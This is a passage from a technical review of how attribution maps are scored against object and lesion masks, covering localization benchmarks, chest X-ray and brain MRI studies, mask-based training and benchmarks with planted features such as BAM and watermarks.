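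### The faucet above the sink

This problem appears in the paper that introduced the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures of their method, in which the map for "sink" peaks on the faucet and the map for "skis" peaks on the ski poles. They explain that faucets and sinks often occur together, and write that the network's attention "falsely focuses on the faucet". But if the network had learned to recognize sinks by their faucets, the map correctly showed what the network used, and the pointing game was wrong to count it as a miss.

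The same paper treats a similar map differently. For another classifier, trained on tags that people had attached to stock photographs, the map for "father" concentrates on the child in the picture. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier associates fathers with the presence of a child, and do not call the map false. They judged the two maps differently only because they were asking where the object was for "sink" and what the classifier had learned for "father".

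Later work on object detectors supports the view that the network had learned to associate faucets with sinks. A detector returns boxes with labels rather than one label for the whole image. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, which covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records how closely the detector's best remaining box matches the original in position and class. A pixel gets a high attribution if the match tends to be good when that pixel is visible. When the researchers averaged the maps of all detected sinks, they found high attribution above the box. They then realized that the annotators had not counted the faucet as part of the sink. One of their maps for skis also gives high attribution to the poles. These were different networks from the one Zhang and colleagues tested, so the results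 do not prove that the older maps were right, but they make a learned association the more likely explanation.

The D-RISE paper also explains that mask scores assume the model uses only the object, while a faithful map for a biased model should mark the important context too. It still reports pointing-game scores against masks (85% for D-RISE, 52% for the gradient and 42% for Grad-CAM), alongside deletion and insertion. A sink map that correctly peaked on the faucet would have counted as a miss and lowered the 85%.

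### A face instead of a whole body

Even if experiments show that a network ignores the background, a correct map does not necessarily cover the whole object, because the network may need only part of it. D-RISE maps give cat faces more importance than cat bodies, and one map for "laptop" centres on the Apple logo. If the network needs only the face to recognize a cat, a map that covers the whole cat overstates what the network used.

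Of the four main localization scores, only IoU and rank accuracy penalize a map that highlights just the face for leaving out the body. Choosing either over the pointing game or mass accuracy therefore changes what counts as a correct map.

Stalder and colleagues provide an example in numbers. Their method trains a second network to produce a mask for each class, and they compared it with earlier methods on 210 photographs from PASCAL VOC. One of their scores was IoU. Another combines the area of the map with the probability that the classifier gives to the correct classes when it sees only the marked region:

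score = log(area) − log(probability)

The area is a fraction of the image, counted as at least 5%. Lower scores are better, and a small region scores well if it is enough for the classifier. The table shows results for the VGG-16 classifier. RTIS is an older method that also trains a network to draw masks, and the researchers adapted it to photographs with several labels.

| Map | IoU with the object (%) | Area and probability (lower is better) |
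|---|---|---|
| Object mask itself | 100 | −0.98 |
| Whole image | 33.7 | 0.15 |
| RTIS, adapted | 39.9 | −0.31 |
| Stalder and colleagues | 38.0 | −1.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.8 | −1.41 |
| iGOS++ | 24.1 | −1.88 |

iGOS++ has the best result in the right-hand column and the worst IoU of any method they tested. It kept this double position with both classifiers and on both photograph collections in the study. On IoU, both iGOS++ and Grad-CAM did worse than marking the entire image. And the object mask, the supposed correct answer, loses to three of the methods on the area score, because a smaller region than the whole object was enough for the classifier.

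The area score favours small maps by design, and it requires the classifier to judge cut-out fragments unlike anything in its training data, so the results don't establish that iGOS++ is the most faithful method. But the table does show that filling the object and finding a sufficient region are separate aims, and that a method can do well at one by doing badly at the other.

Stalder and colleagues concede that covering the whole object is the wrong ideal in some situations, for instance when the classifier needs the face and not the body. They defend the scores as a standardized assessment when several are read together. This is a reasonable way to describe maps, but when the scores disagree, as they do here, a reader cannot use them to decide which map to believe.

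### When context predicts the label better than parts of the object do

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) proved in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that even a network that has learned the statistics of its data perfectly can produce maps that don't match the masks. Weakly supervised object localization is the task of finding an object's outline or box after training only on labels for whole images. The usual approach is to train a classifier and threshold a map such as CAM.

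Their model of the task treats an image as a collection of patches, each showing one kind of thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, sky or water. Suppose that the method knows the exact probability that an image has the label "duck" given that it contains a particular kind of patch, and uses this probability as the patch's score. Some threshold then separates object from background perfectly if and only if every kind of object patch scores at least as high as every kind of background patch. For feet and water, the condition is that the ratio

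α = p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water)

is at least 1. If it is below 1, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

Suppose a collection has 300 patches of webbed feet, 200 in duck photographs and 100 in goose photographs, and 10,000 patches of water, 9,000 of them in duck photographs. Then p(duck | feet) is 0.67, p(duck | water) is 0.90, and α is 0.74. Water is better evidence for the label "duck" than feet are, so an accurate map of the evidence would rank the water above the duck's feet.

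Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem by noting that duck photographs contain far more water than feet. This imbalance causes the problem only if the object's part is also ambiguous, as webbed feet are here because geese have them too. If webbed feet appeared only in duck photographs, p(duck | feet) would be 1 however rare they were, and α could not fall below 1. Ambiguous parts are common, since fur, wheels and legs belong to many classes.

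Their formula also implies that changing the data can help. Adding photographs of water without ducks lowers p(duck | water). With 8,000 more water patches from such photographs, it drops to 0.50 and α rises to 1.33. Collecting more duck photographs in which the feet are visible also helps. Without such changes, a method needs information from outside the labels about where objects are. The theorem covers only scores equal to these probabilities, so a method that also used, for example, the fact that objects tend to have closed outlines could do better.

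Choe and colleagues argue that, in practice, knowledge of where the objects are came from the masks. Methods after CAM tried to spread the map over the whole object, for example by hiding the most distinctive parts during training so that the network had to learn from the rest. Published results rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. But researchers had chosen the methods' settings by checking results on the test images, searching over thresholds or looking at examples, all of which use some knowledge of where the objects are.

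Choe and colleagues gave CAM and five later methods the same small set of images with boxes or masks, 5 to 25 per class, and tried 30 randomly chosen settings of each method on them. They scored each method at its best threshold or without a threshold. Over three networks and three image collections, CAM averaged 63.8%, and the best later method averaged 0.2 points more. In an extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), they scored networks at the end of training, because localization accuracy fluctuates too much early on for its peak to be meaningful. CAM then averaged 64.5%, and the five later methods scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower.

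Much of the earlier progress seems to have come from the threshold. Several papers kept every pixel above a fixed fraction of the maximum, often 20%. A method that raises the values on a duck's body relative to its face gets a larger box at that threshold, but the best possible box from the map may be no better than before. Attribution methods can also score higher in this way when researchers choose their settings by localization score. The maps move closer to the masks even though the network has not changed.

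### Where mask scores hold up

These objections don't apply when the goal is localization. A person who wants to find boats in photographs has no use for a map that highlights the water, even if it explains the classifier perfectly, so the map should get a low score. Zhang and colleagues state that localization was their ultimate aim, so "falsely" is a fair word for the faucet. This defence covers only claims about finding objects, so it doesn't cover a paper that introduces a method as an explanation of a network and supports it with IoU.

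A masking method can locate objects better in a version that is less suited to explaining a particular network. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained a network to draw masks so that a classifier could recognize the object from the marked region but was left uncertain by the rest. They trained one version against a single fixed classifier and another against a changing pool of classifiers. The second version looks for every region that some classifier might use, and Phang and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. Its masks were larger on average and gave more accurate bounding boxes, with a localization error of 33.4% against 35.7% for the first version.

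Another, more practical objection to using these maps to locate objects is that training directly on a few images with boxes or masks can work better. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network on the few such images they had set aside for choosing settings. It averaged 75.7%, compared with 64.0% for the best combination of methods trained on labels.

Researchers who want to evaluate explanations can limit mask scores to networks that have passed an intervention test. Xiao and colleagues trained a network that might qualify, using objects pasted onto random backgrounds so that the background no longer predicted the label. Its accuracy was 15%, barely above chance, on images with only a background. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five kinds of test image that contained the right object. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs than a network trained on them, because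 it ignores useful context. For a network like this, attribution on the background is probably a mistake, so the pointing game and mass accuracy are reasonable tests. IoU and rank accuracy are still unsuitable, because the experiment did not show that the network uses the whole object.

A network can also be accurate over a test set and still rely on the background in individual photographs. A stricter check would swap the background of each photograph several times and keep only the photographs whose class score barely changes. But such selection removes every network and photograph with a shortcut in the background, so an attribution method's good score on what remains cannot show that the method would reveal such a shortcut.

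The last defence is that a method with much better maps may still come out ahead on average, because all methods in a comparison usually explain the same network on the same photographs, so context should lower all their scores. The D-RISE results fit this, since deletion and insertion ranked the three methods in the same order as the pointing game. But D-RISE and the gradient almost tied on deletion, scoring 0.044 and 0.046 (lower is better), although they were 33 points apart in the pointing game. The comparison was also an easy one, since the gradient and Grad-CAM had been designed for classifiers and could not account for the position of a detector's box.

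Averaging over many photographs removes random errors but not a method's general tendency to mark objects, which raises its score whenever the network used something else. In the cow-and-grass example, the method that ignored the network would stay 30 points ahead of the perfect one no matter how many similar photographs were added. An average mask score can therefore reveal that a method's maps miss the object when interventions have shown that the network relies on it. Among methods that already find the object most of the time, a higher score may mean a more faithful map or only a stronger preference for objects.

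## Lesion masks, and training a network to match a mask

In medical imaging, the object in the mask is usually a lesion, an area of diseased or damaged tissue, and people want the network to use it. A classifier that detects disease from anything else may fail at another hospital. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which classifiers used other parts of the image. Zech and colleagues found a pneumonia classifier that sometimes relied on the small "L" or "R" that marks the patient's left or right side on an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues found COVID-19 classifiers that relied on such markers and on the borders of the image.

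A lesion mask therefore marks the part of the image a network should use. As with photographs of cows, we still don't know which part a given network does use.

Researchers can also use masks drawn by specialists to compute a human score. They can ask other specialists to mark the same images, then score those marks as if they were attribution maps.

### Two older chest X-ray studies

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight attribution methods on two public collections, one with masks of collapsed lungs and one with boxes around pneumonia. They treated each pixel's attribution as a guess about whether the pixel lies in the marked region. Precision is the share of pixels with attributions above a given threshold that lie in the region, and recall is the share of the region's pixels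 with attributions above that threshold. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map.

They compared the methods with two references. One was a single picture, the same for every patient, made by averaging all the masks or boxes in the training and validation images. The other was a network trained directly on masks or boxes.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
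|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on masks or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method that clearly beat the average mask on either collection. But it was also among the methods that depended least on what the network had learned, and it failed the weight-scrambling test on both collections. Even with fully random weights, its maps resembled the original ones more than maps of two different patients typically resemble each other.

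Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a human score for comparison. Two radiologists drew the reference masks for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Three others drew their own masks and picked the single most representative point for each finding. The researchers tested seven attribution methods, using groups of 30 networks whose predictions they combined. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally did best, so they compared that combination with the three radiologists.

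Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its pointing score was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times in one image. For lung lesions, the IoU was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings. For one of them, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), it was 56.1% higher, so radiologists evidently disagree a good deal about where consolidation ends.

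The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the highest pixel of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the network or the attribution method could cause such a result.

The human score is a fair target for a tool that finds lesions but an odd one for an explanation. The radiologists knew which findings were present and marked where they were, whereas the map is supposed to show what led the network to its prediction. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart, where a radiologist outlines the whole heart but a network may need only its edges.

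### A breast MRI study from September 2026

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) found that attribution maps can highlight the same lesion and still differ widely in tests of faithfulness. They trained a vision transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They had 1,022 scans and used 116 of them for testing. In their malignant example, every attribution method that makes a separate map for each class highlighted the lesion, although Grad-CAM's map was more spread out.

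Deletion and insertion separated these methods clearly. The researchers removed patches by blocking them inside the transformer's computation rather than painting over the scan. On deletion, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, the closely related HiResCAM scored 0.417, and a random order scored 0.512. On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.637, but Grad-SAM, which combines attention weights with gradients, scored only 0.525, little more than the 0.505 of a random order.

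When they painted the patches black instead, the differences almost disappeared. Grad-CAM scored 0.347 on deletion, HiResCAM 0.358 and the random order 0.355. The unnatural black squares probably lowered the network's confidence wherever they were placed.

The study is limited because Poolpol and colleagues judged the overlap with lesions by eye instead of computing a mask score, and because their network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Still, maps that fell on the lesion had insertion scores that were good in some cases and nearly random in others.

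### When the mask score becomes a target

If maps miss the lesion, an obvious response is to change the network until they hit it. One way is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = classification error + λ · Σ_{i not in M} aᵢ²

Here M is the lesion mask, aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, and λ is the weight of the penalty. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier methods that train maps in a similar way, including GradMask and GAIN.

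The penalty acts on the map, so the network can lower it without giving up a shortcut. Suppose aᵢ is the gradient and a side marker on an X-ray adds σ(40(b − ½)) to the class score, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and b is 0 when the marker is absent and 1 when it is present. The function's gradient is below 0.0000001 at both values, so the penalty is practically zero on every training image. But adding the marker still raises the class score by almost 1. This example is constructed, and we would need experiments to learn how often real networks do something similar.

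Another way is to change the architecture. MedicalPatchNet, the network that Wienholt and colleagues built, cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately for every disease and averages the scores:

Z = (1/64) · Σ zᵢ

No patch can influence another's score, so zᵢ/64 is exactly what patch i contributes to Z. The network detected the ten findings of the earlier study about as well as an ordinary network built from the same components (area under the ROC curve 0.907 against 0.908). Its maps hit the marked region in 48.5% of cases on average, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a radiologist.

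Just over half of the peaks still missed the lesion. A patch 64 pixels wide can easily peak beside a small lesion, but many of the misses probably occurred because the network's strongest evidence lay elsewhere. For an X-ray that the network wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung, the map traced a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition.

The method with the highest IoU depended on which X-rays were included in the average. When the average included X-rays where only the map or only the radiologists had marked a region, MedicalPatchNet scored highest at 0.069, while the maps of the ordinary network reached at most 0.054. On X-rays where both had marked a region, MedicalPatchNet reached at most 0.168, while Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, reached 0.238 on the ordinary network. Wienholt and colleagues warn against choosing explanations by mask scores, because a method that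 highlights random bones would sometimes highlight a fracture, while one that correctly showed a network's reliance on side markers never would.

### More overlap on brain tumours, but no clear gain in faithfulness

Akter and colleagues tested a training method that raises overlap without using any masks. Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency crops or flips each training image and requires the Grad-CAM map to follow. If Tᵢ is the change made to image i, the map of the changed image should match the original map after the same change, and it should match it better than the maps of other images do:

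Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where s(i, j) is the similarity between image i's original map, changed by Tᵢ, and the map of the changed image j. The constant τ, here 0.5, controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The researchers added this term to the classification error with a weight of 0.25.

The data were 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three kinds of tumour, and tumour masks drawn by radiologists. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and trained five times, holding out a different group for testing each time, so no patient appeared in both training and testing in the same run. They used the same ResNet-50 architecture with and without the consistency term. The table gives averages over the five groups.

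| | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 93.63 | 94.87 |
| Pointing game (%) | 27.24 | 36.02 |
| Mass accuracy (%) | 11.17 | 18.01 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Region removal works like deletion but removes regions of similar pixels, 70 per image. Both mask scores rose, while insertion improved, deletion worsened and the region removal score did not change. The differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the typical variation between patient groups, and they do not hold for every tumour type. For meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 and insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90.

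These numbers are also hard to compare because insertion and deletion both record the class probability on damaged images, and the two columns come from different networks. A network that stays more confident when an image is damaged gets a higher value on both tests, whatever its map looks like. Both values rose by 0.05, as one would expect if the networks differed in this way. Repeating the tests on each network with the pixels in random order would show how much of the change is unrelated to the maps.

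The results are strangest for pituitary tumours. Both versions classified over 94% of them correctly, but the ordinary network's map peaked on the tumour in only 7.13% of cases, and the consistency term raised this to 12.67%. This may be partly because the maps are coarse, since the layer used for Grad-CAM has only 12 by 12 cells for the whole slice. But the network may also be able to classify these slices without using the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, achieved high accuracy on this collection with no information about the tumour itself. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) They suggest that the radiologists' choice of slices revealed the tumour type. For example, a slice that passes through the pituitary gland may be enough to suggest a pituitary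 tumour.

Other medical datasets have similar problems. *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025) reports networks that picked up traces of how researchers had prepared the scans.

A map that moves onto the tumour could therefore be moving away from the parts of the image the network uses. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know whether this happened. They tested one type of network, one attribution method and one random seed, and did not measure the consistency that the training was meant to improve. Their results support the warning in their title but do not rule out that the network came to rely more on the tumour.

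### Rewarding a model for looking in the right place

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, went further and used the mask score itself as a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. People had drawn a box around the part of each image that matters for the question. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was the sum of scores for a correct answer, the right format, and the mass accuracy of the attribution map.

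Mass accuracy rose from 19.26% to 30.08%, and the pointing game score rose from 24.49% to 38.63%. Much of this gain came without the map reward, as training with only the other two rewards raised mass accuracy to 25.32% and the pointing game score to 32.58%.

The maps count only what each part of the image adds to the output directly through the model's attention layers, not what it adds through indirect routes. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work that found the indirect routes minor. They also checked the maps with deletion and insertion tests, but on a smaller model that had not yet been trained with the map reward. Rewarding direct contributions could lead the model to use background evidence through the indirect routes instead, which the maps leave out.

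They therefore also tested reliance without a map, by adding random noise inside or outside the box and recording the accuracy. The column headings of their results seem to be out of order, since as printed, stronger noise would make the model more accurate. With the likely order restored, the weaker noise inside the box lowered accuracy by 10.0 points for the original model and 16.4 for the trained model. Outside the box, it lowered accuracy by 6.9 and 8.0 points. The stronger noise inside the box lowered accuracy by 20.3 points for the original model and 25.5 for the trained model, and outside the box it lowered accuracy by 15.4 points for both.

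The trained model thus depends more on the marked region, which is evidence that training changed more than the map. But Gong and colleagues write that background noise hurt the trained model less, and their numbers do not show this, whichever order the columns are in. They also compared the trained model only with the original, and a model trained without the map reward might have changed in the same way.

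### A map on the object for the wrong reason

Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, found that a design raised overlap but made the network more dependent on the background. They added a fixed rule to every layer that strengthens or weakens each unit according to the activity around it. The rule is modelled on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off depending on their neighbours. On images of handwritten digits, gradient maps became much more concentrated on the digit.

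The rule is most sensitive near the edges of the strokes, so some of the concentration might come from the rule rather than from what the network had learned. Cohen and Gilmore checked this by replacing the digit's pixels with noise, then doing the same to an equal number of background pixels. They also recomputed the gradient after cutting the rule's own path from output to input.

The convolutional network passed both checks. Cutting off the rule's route concentrated its map even more on the digit, and noise on the background hardly affected its accuracy. In the fully connected network, where every unit receives input from the whole image, cutting off that route left almost no gradient, so nearly all of the map had come from the rule.

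The table compares the noise tests from both studies. Each entry gives the value without the new training or rule, then with it. For the digits, the map score is the average attribution of a digit pixel divided by that of a background pixel.

| | Map score | Accuracy lost, noise on object (points) | Accuracy lost, noise on background (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1, weaker noise | 19% → 30% | 10.0 → 16.4 | 6.9 → 8.0 |
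| ConwayNet, convolutional | 3 → 13 | 24.6 → 38.3 | 32.0 → 2.5 |
| ConwayNet, fully connected | 2 → 5 | 4.0 → 11.2 | 1.5 → 16.7 |

The map score rose in every row, and so did the damage from noise on the object. Only the last column distinguishes the three cases. Originally, noise on the digit hurt the fully connected network more than noise on the background did. With the rule, the network's map looked better, but noise on the background hurt it more.

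### A test of the network instead of its map

To show that training has changed what a medical network relies on, one would need pairs of networks that differ only in the map term, trained with several random seeds. One would then alter the lesion and an equal area of its surroundings separately, and compare how much the class score changes. If the map term has made a network rely more on the lesion, its score should change more than the other network's when the lesion is altered, and less when the surroundings are altered.

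Noise is a crude way to do this because it adds false strokes to the black background of a digit image, so accuracy can fall even if the network never treated the background as evidence. For brain scans, it would be better to replace the tumour with healthy tissue from another patient and, in a separate test, to keep the tumour and change the rest of the slice. Pasting also leaves traces, so some images should have healthy tissue pasted over healthy tissue as a control.

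Researchers could also test both networks on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, such as X-rays from a hospital that places its side markers differently. If the network trained with the map term loses less accuracy on these images than the one trained without it, it depends less on the shortcut, even if the two networks' maps look the same.

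## Photographs altered so that the relevant region is known

Researchers can edit photographs before training to control what predicts the label, rather than trying to work out afterwards what the network relies on. A feature that they add and tie to the label is called a planted feature. If it is the only thing that predicts the label, an accurate network has to use it, and a correct attribution map has to mark it. This condition is hard to meet because the rest of the photograph usually predicts the label too.

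### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, a method that gives one number for how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as stripes, that people define with example images. To test it on a case where they roughly knew the right answer, they wrote the class name at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different noise level p, the probability that a random word such as "rabbit" replaces the class name.

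A network could learn from the picture, the caption or both, so the researchers tested each network on photographs without captions. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than the caption at every noise level, even when the caption had always been right during training. A planted feature can therefore predict the label perfectly and still go largely unused. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, so the networks trained on reliable captions had depended on them more.

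The researchers call this an approximate ground truth. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify the picture alone, but it might still use a caption when there is one. Putting the word "cucumber" on a photograph of a cab would have tested that directly.

They then asked 50 people to judge from attribution maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. People chose correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the right answer, the other did not. The experiment tested how people read the maps, so the maps themselves may have been better than the 52% suggests.

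### Dogs pasted into bedrooms

Yang and Kim wanted a test that needs no human judges, so they built a benchmark, BAM, by cutting objects out of COCO photographs and pasting them into photographs of places. BAM has ten object classes, including backpack, bird and dog, and ten scene classes, including bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene's size, pasted it at a random position, and left out scenes that already contained one of the ten objects.

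Every image has two correct labels, so they could train two ResNet-50 networks on the same pictures, one to name the object and one to name the scene. They then removed either the object or the scene from the images. The table gives the accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 10%.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |
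| Object on plain grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |

The two drops to chance are less informative than the accuracies of 95.5% and 93.1%. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so no network could name a missing object from the scene behind it. The two accuracies show that each network does its task at least as well without the part it was not trained to name. The same dog should therefore get more attribution in a map for the object network than in one for the scene network.

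Yang and Kim use BAM to make claims only about relative importance, between two networks or between two images. They do not claim that the dog should get zero attribution from the scene network. Removing the dog also uncovers the scenery behind it, so the rise from 94.0% to 95.5% shows only that the dog was less useful than what it covered. The network may still react to the dog. A test that required zero would also give a perfect score to a map that was zero everywhere, and it would favour methods whose values happen to be small.

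They also varied how strongly a dog indicates the scene. In the first of ten training sets, dogs appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and in no other scene. Each further set added dogs to one more scene class, until all ten had them. Removing the dog from test pictures of bamboo forests lowered the network's accuracy by 14 to 21 points when up to six classes had dogs, and by at most 2 points when seven or more had them. That looks more like a step than a gradual decline, so the ten networks may not represent ten distinct levels of the dog's importance. Even the network trained on the first set recognized 78% of bamboo forests without a dog.

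### The three BAM measures

The measures use the average attribution inside the object's region, with each map first scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let g(f, x) be this average for network f and image x, and let G(f) be the mean of g over correctly classified images.

Model contrast compares the two networks on the same images:

contrast = G(object network) − G(scene network)

A higher value is better. Input dependence uses only the scene network and compares each image with the same scene without the object. It is the share of images for which

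g(scene network, with object) < g(scene network, without object)

where g covers the same pixels both times. Random regions score about 50%.

Input independence works with any network and any photographs. The researchers start with the pixels of a dog and adjust them until adding the dog to a picture leaves the scores for all classes almost unchanged. The measure is the share of pictures in which the attribution of that region changes by less than 10%:

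|g(f, with dog) − g(f, without dog)| / g(f, without dog) < 0.1

The reasoning is that a dog with no effect on the output should not receive attribution. But the output could also stay the same because some of the dog's pixels raise a class score and others lower it by the same amount. A faithful map would then mark those pixels, and the measure would count this as an error.

TCAV had the highest model contrast, with Grad-CAM close behind. In the series of ten networks, only these two tracked the change in accuracy closely, while Guided Backpropagation showed the edges of the dog almost regardless of how much the dog mattered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on input dependence. They also did better on input independence than most other methods, which gave the ineffective dog much more attribution than the scenery in over 80% of pictures. The gradient did well on both comparisons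 between images but had low contrast between networks.

### A larger version with a different order

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, enlarged BAM to 53 object classes and 100 scene classes, with about 2.6 million training images. They discarded cut-outs that an object detector could not recognize, since many were only fragments of an object.

Their results show that model contrast depends on the scale of a method's values. The table is for ResNet-50. The last column is also the object network's value minus the scene network's, but it uses the object's share of all attribution in the map instead of the average attribution.

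| Method | Average on object, scene network | Average on object, object network | Model contrast | Contrast in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.261 | 0.754 | 0.492 | 0.205 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 0.025 | 0.293 | 0.268 | 0.653 |
| Gradient | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.310 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.046 | 0.285 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.301 |

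Grad-CAM ranks first on difference but last on share. Its values are high everywhere, so its differences are large even though the object's average attribution grows by a factor of only 2.9, compared with 4.7 for the gradient. Its maps for ResNet-50 also have only 7 by 7 cells, so much of the attribution spills over the object's edge. With VGG16, whose maps have 14 by 14 cells, it came second on share.

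The gradient again did best on input dependence, wrongly giving the object more attribution than the scenery in under 1% of images with either network. Grad-CAM made this mistake in 9.0% of images with ResNet-50 and 19.6% with VGG16. Three of the other four methods did better than Grad-CAM with VGG16. Li and colleagues also saw the ranking of methods change when they varied the settings of a single architecture, and they doubt that a ranking from either version carries over to other data.

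### Birds on sky, dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, so that the background alone predicted the label. They then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network reached 97% accuracy on skies and bamboo forests with no animal in them, which they took as proof that it had learned the background.

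They compared maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct answer. The first is a plain mask that marks the whole background and leaves the animal blank. The second multiplies this mask by the method's own map of the background without the animal. They measured agreement with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and was almost exactly 0 for random maps.

With the second mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. With the plain mask, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored only 0.063 and 0.075. VarGrad was the best method by the second mask and the second worst by the plain one, probably because it concentrates its attribution on few pixels, which looks nothing like an evenly marked background. The second mask avoids this problem, but because it comes from the method under test, it mostly measures whether the map stays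 the same when an animal is added, and an edge filter would probably also score well.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that had learned the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the network.

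Both masks have a more basic problem. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same kind of data and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. The 97% shows that the background is enough, but not that the network ignores the animal, so a map that marks some of the bird may be right. They also point out that cutting the dog out of the bamboo leaves a dog-shaped hole. A map that is bright everywhere except inside the hole could come from a network that uses the hole's outline.

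This affects later uses of the design, such as *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023). In one example, Integrated Gradients marked both the object and the background, while a smoothed and squared version marked the blue sky. The paper concludes that the smoothed and squared version is the most promising method for finding such shortcuts. That may be true for a user looking for the sky, but if the network also used the object, the Integrated Gradients map was more accurate.

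### Labels that only the planted feature predicts

Zhou and colleagues solved the problem by making the original photograph useless, or nearly useless, for predicting the new label. With two classes, they first keep each photograph's label with probability r and swap it otherwise. They then edit the photographs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every one now labeled positive.

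A network that uses only the original content cannot be expected to exceed an accuracy of

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.8, a network that recognized every bird would agree with the new labels 80% of the time. A network that scores 95% must be using the watermark for at least some pictures. With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the watermark. A network could beat these limits by luck on a small test set, but with 200 test pictures and r = 0.5, the chance of getting at least 190 right that way is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

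The absence of a watermark can also be informative. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. If a network recognizes negative pictures by checking that the top is empty, attribution to the empty strip is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a "joint effective region" that includes every pixel any of the edits could have changed, even if a given picture was not edited there. Their score is mass accuracy with this region as the mask, computed from absolute attribution values.

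They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of easily confused birds, such as two species of tern, with r = 0.5. For each network, they altered photographs in one of five ways: adding a watermark, blurring the outer parts, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, or adding random noise to a stripe. They then scored attribution maps from five methods on the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

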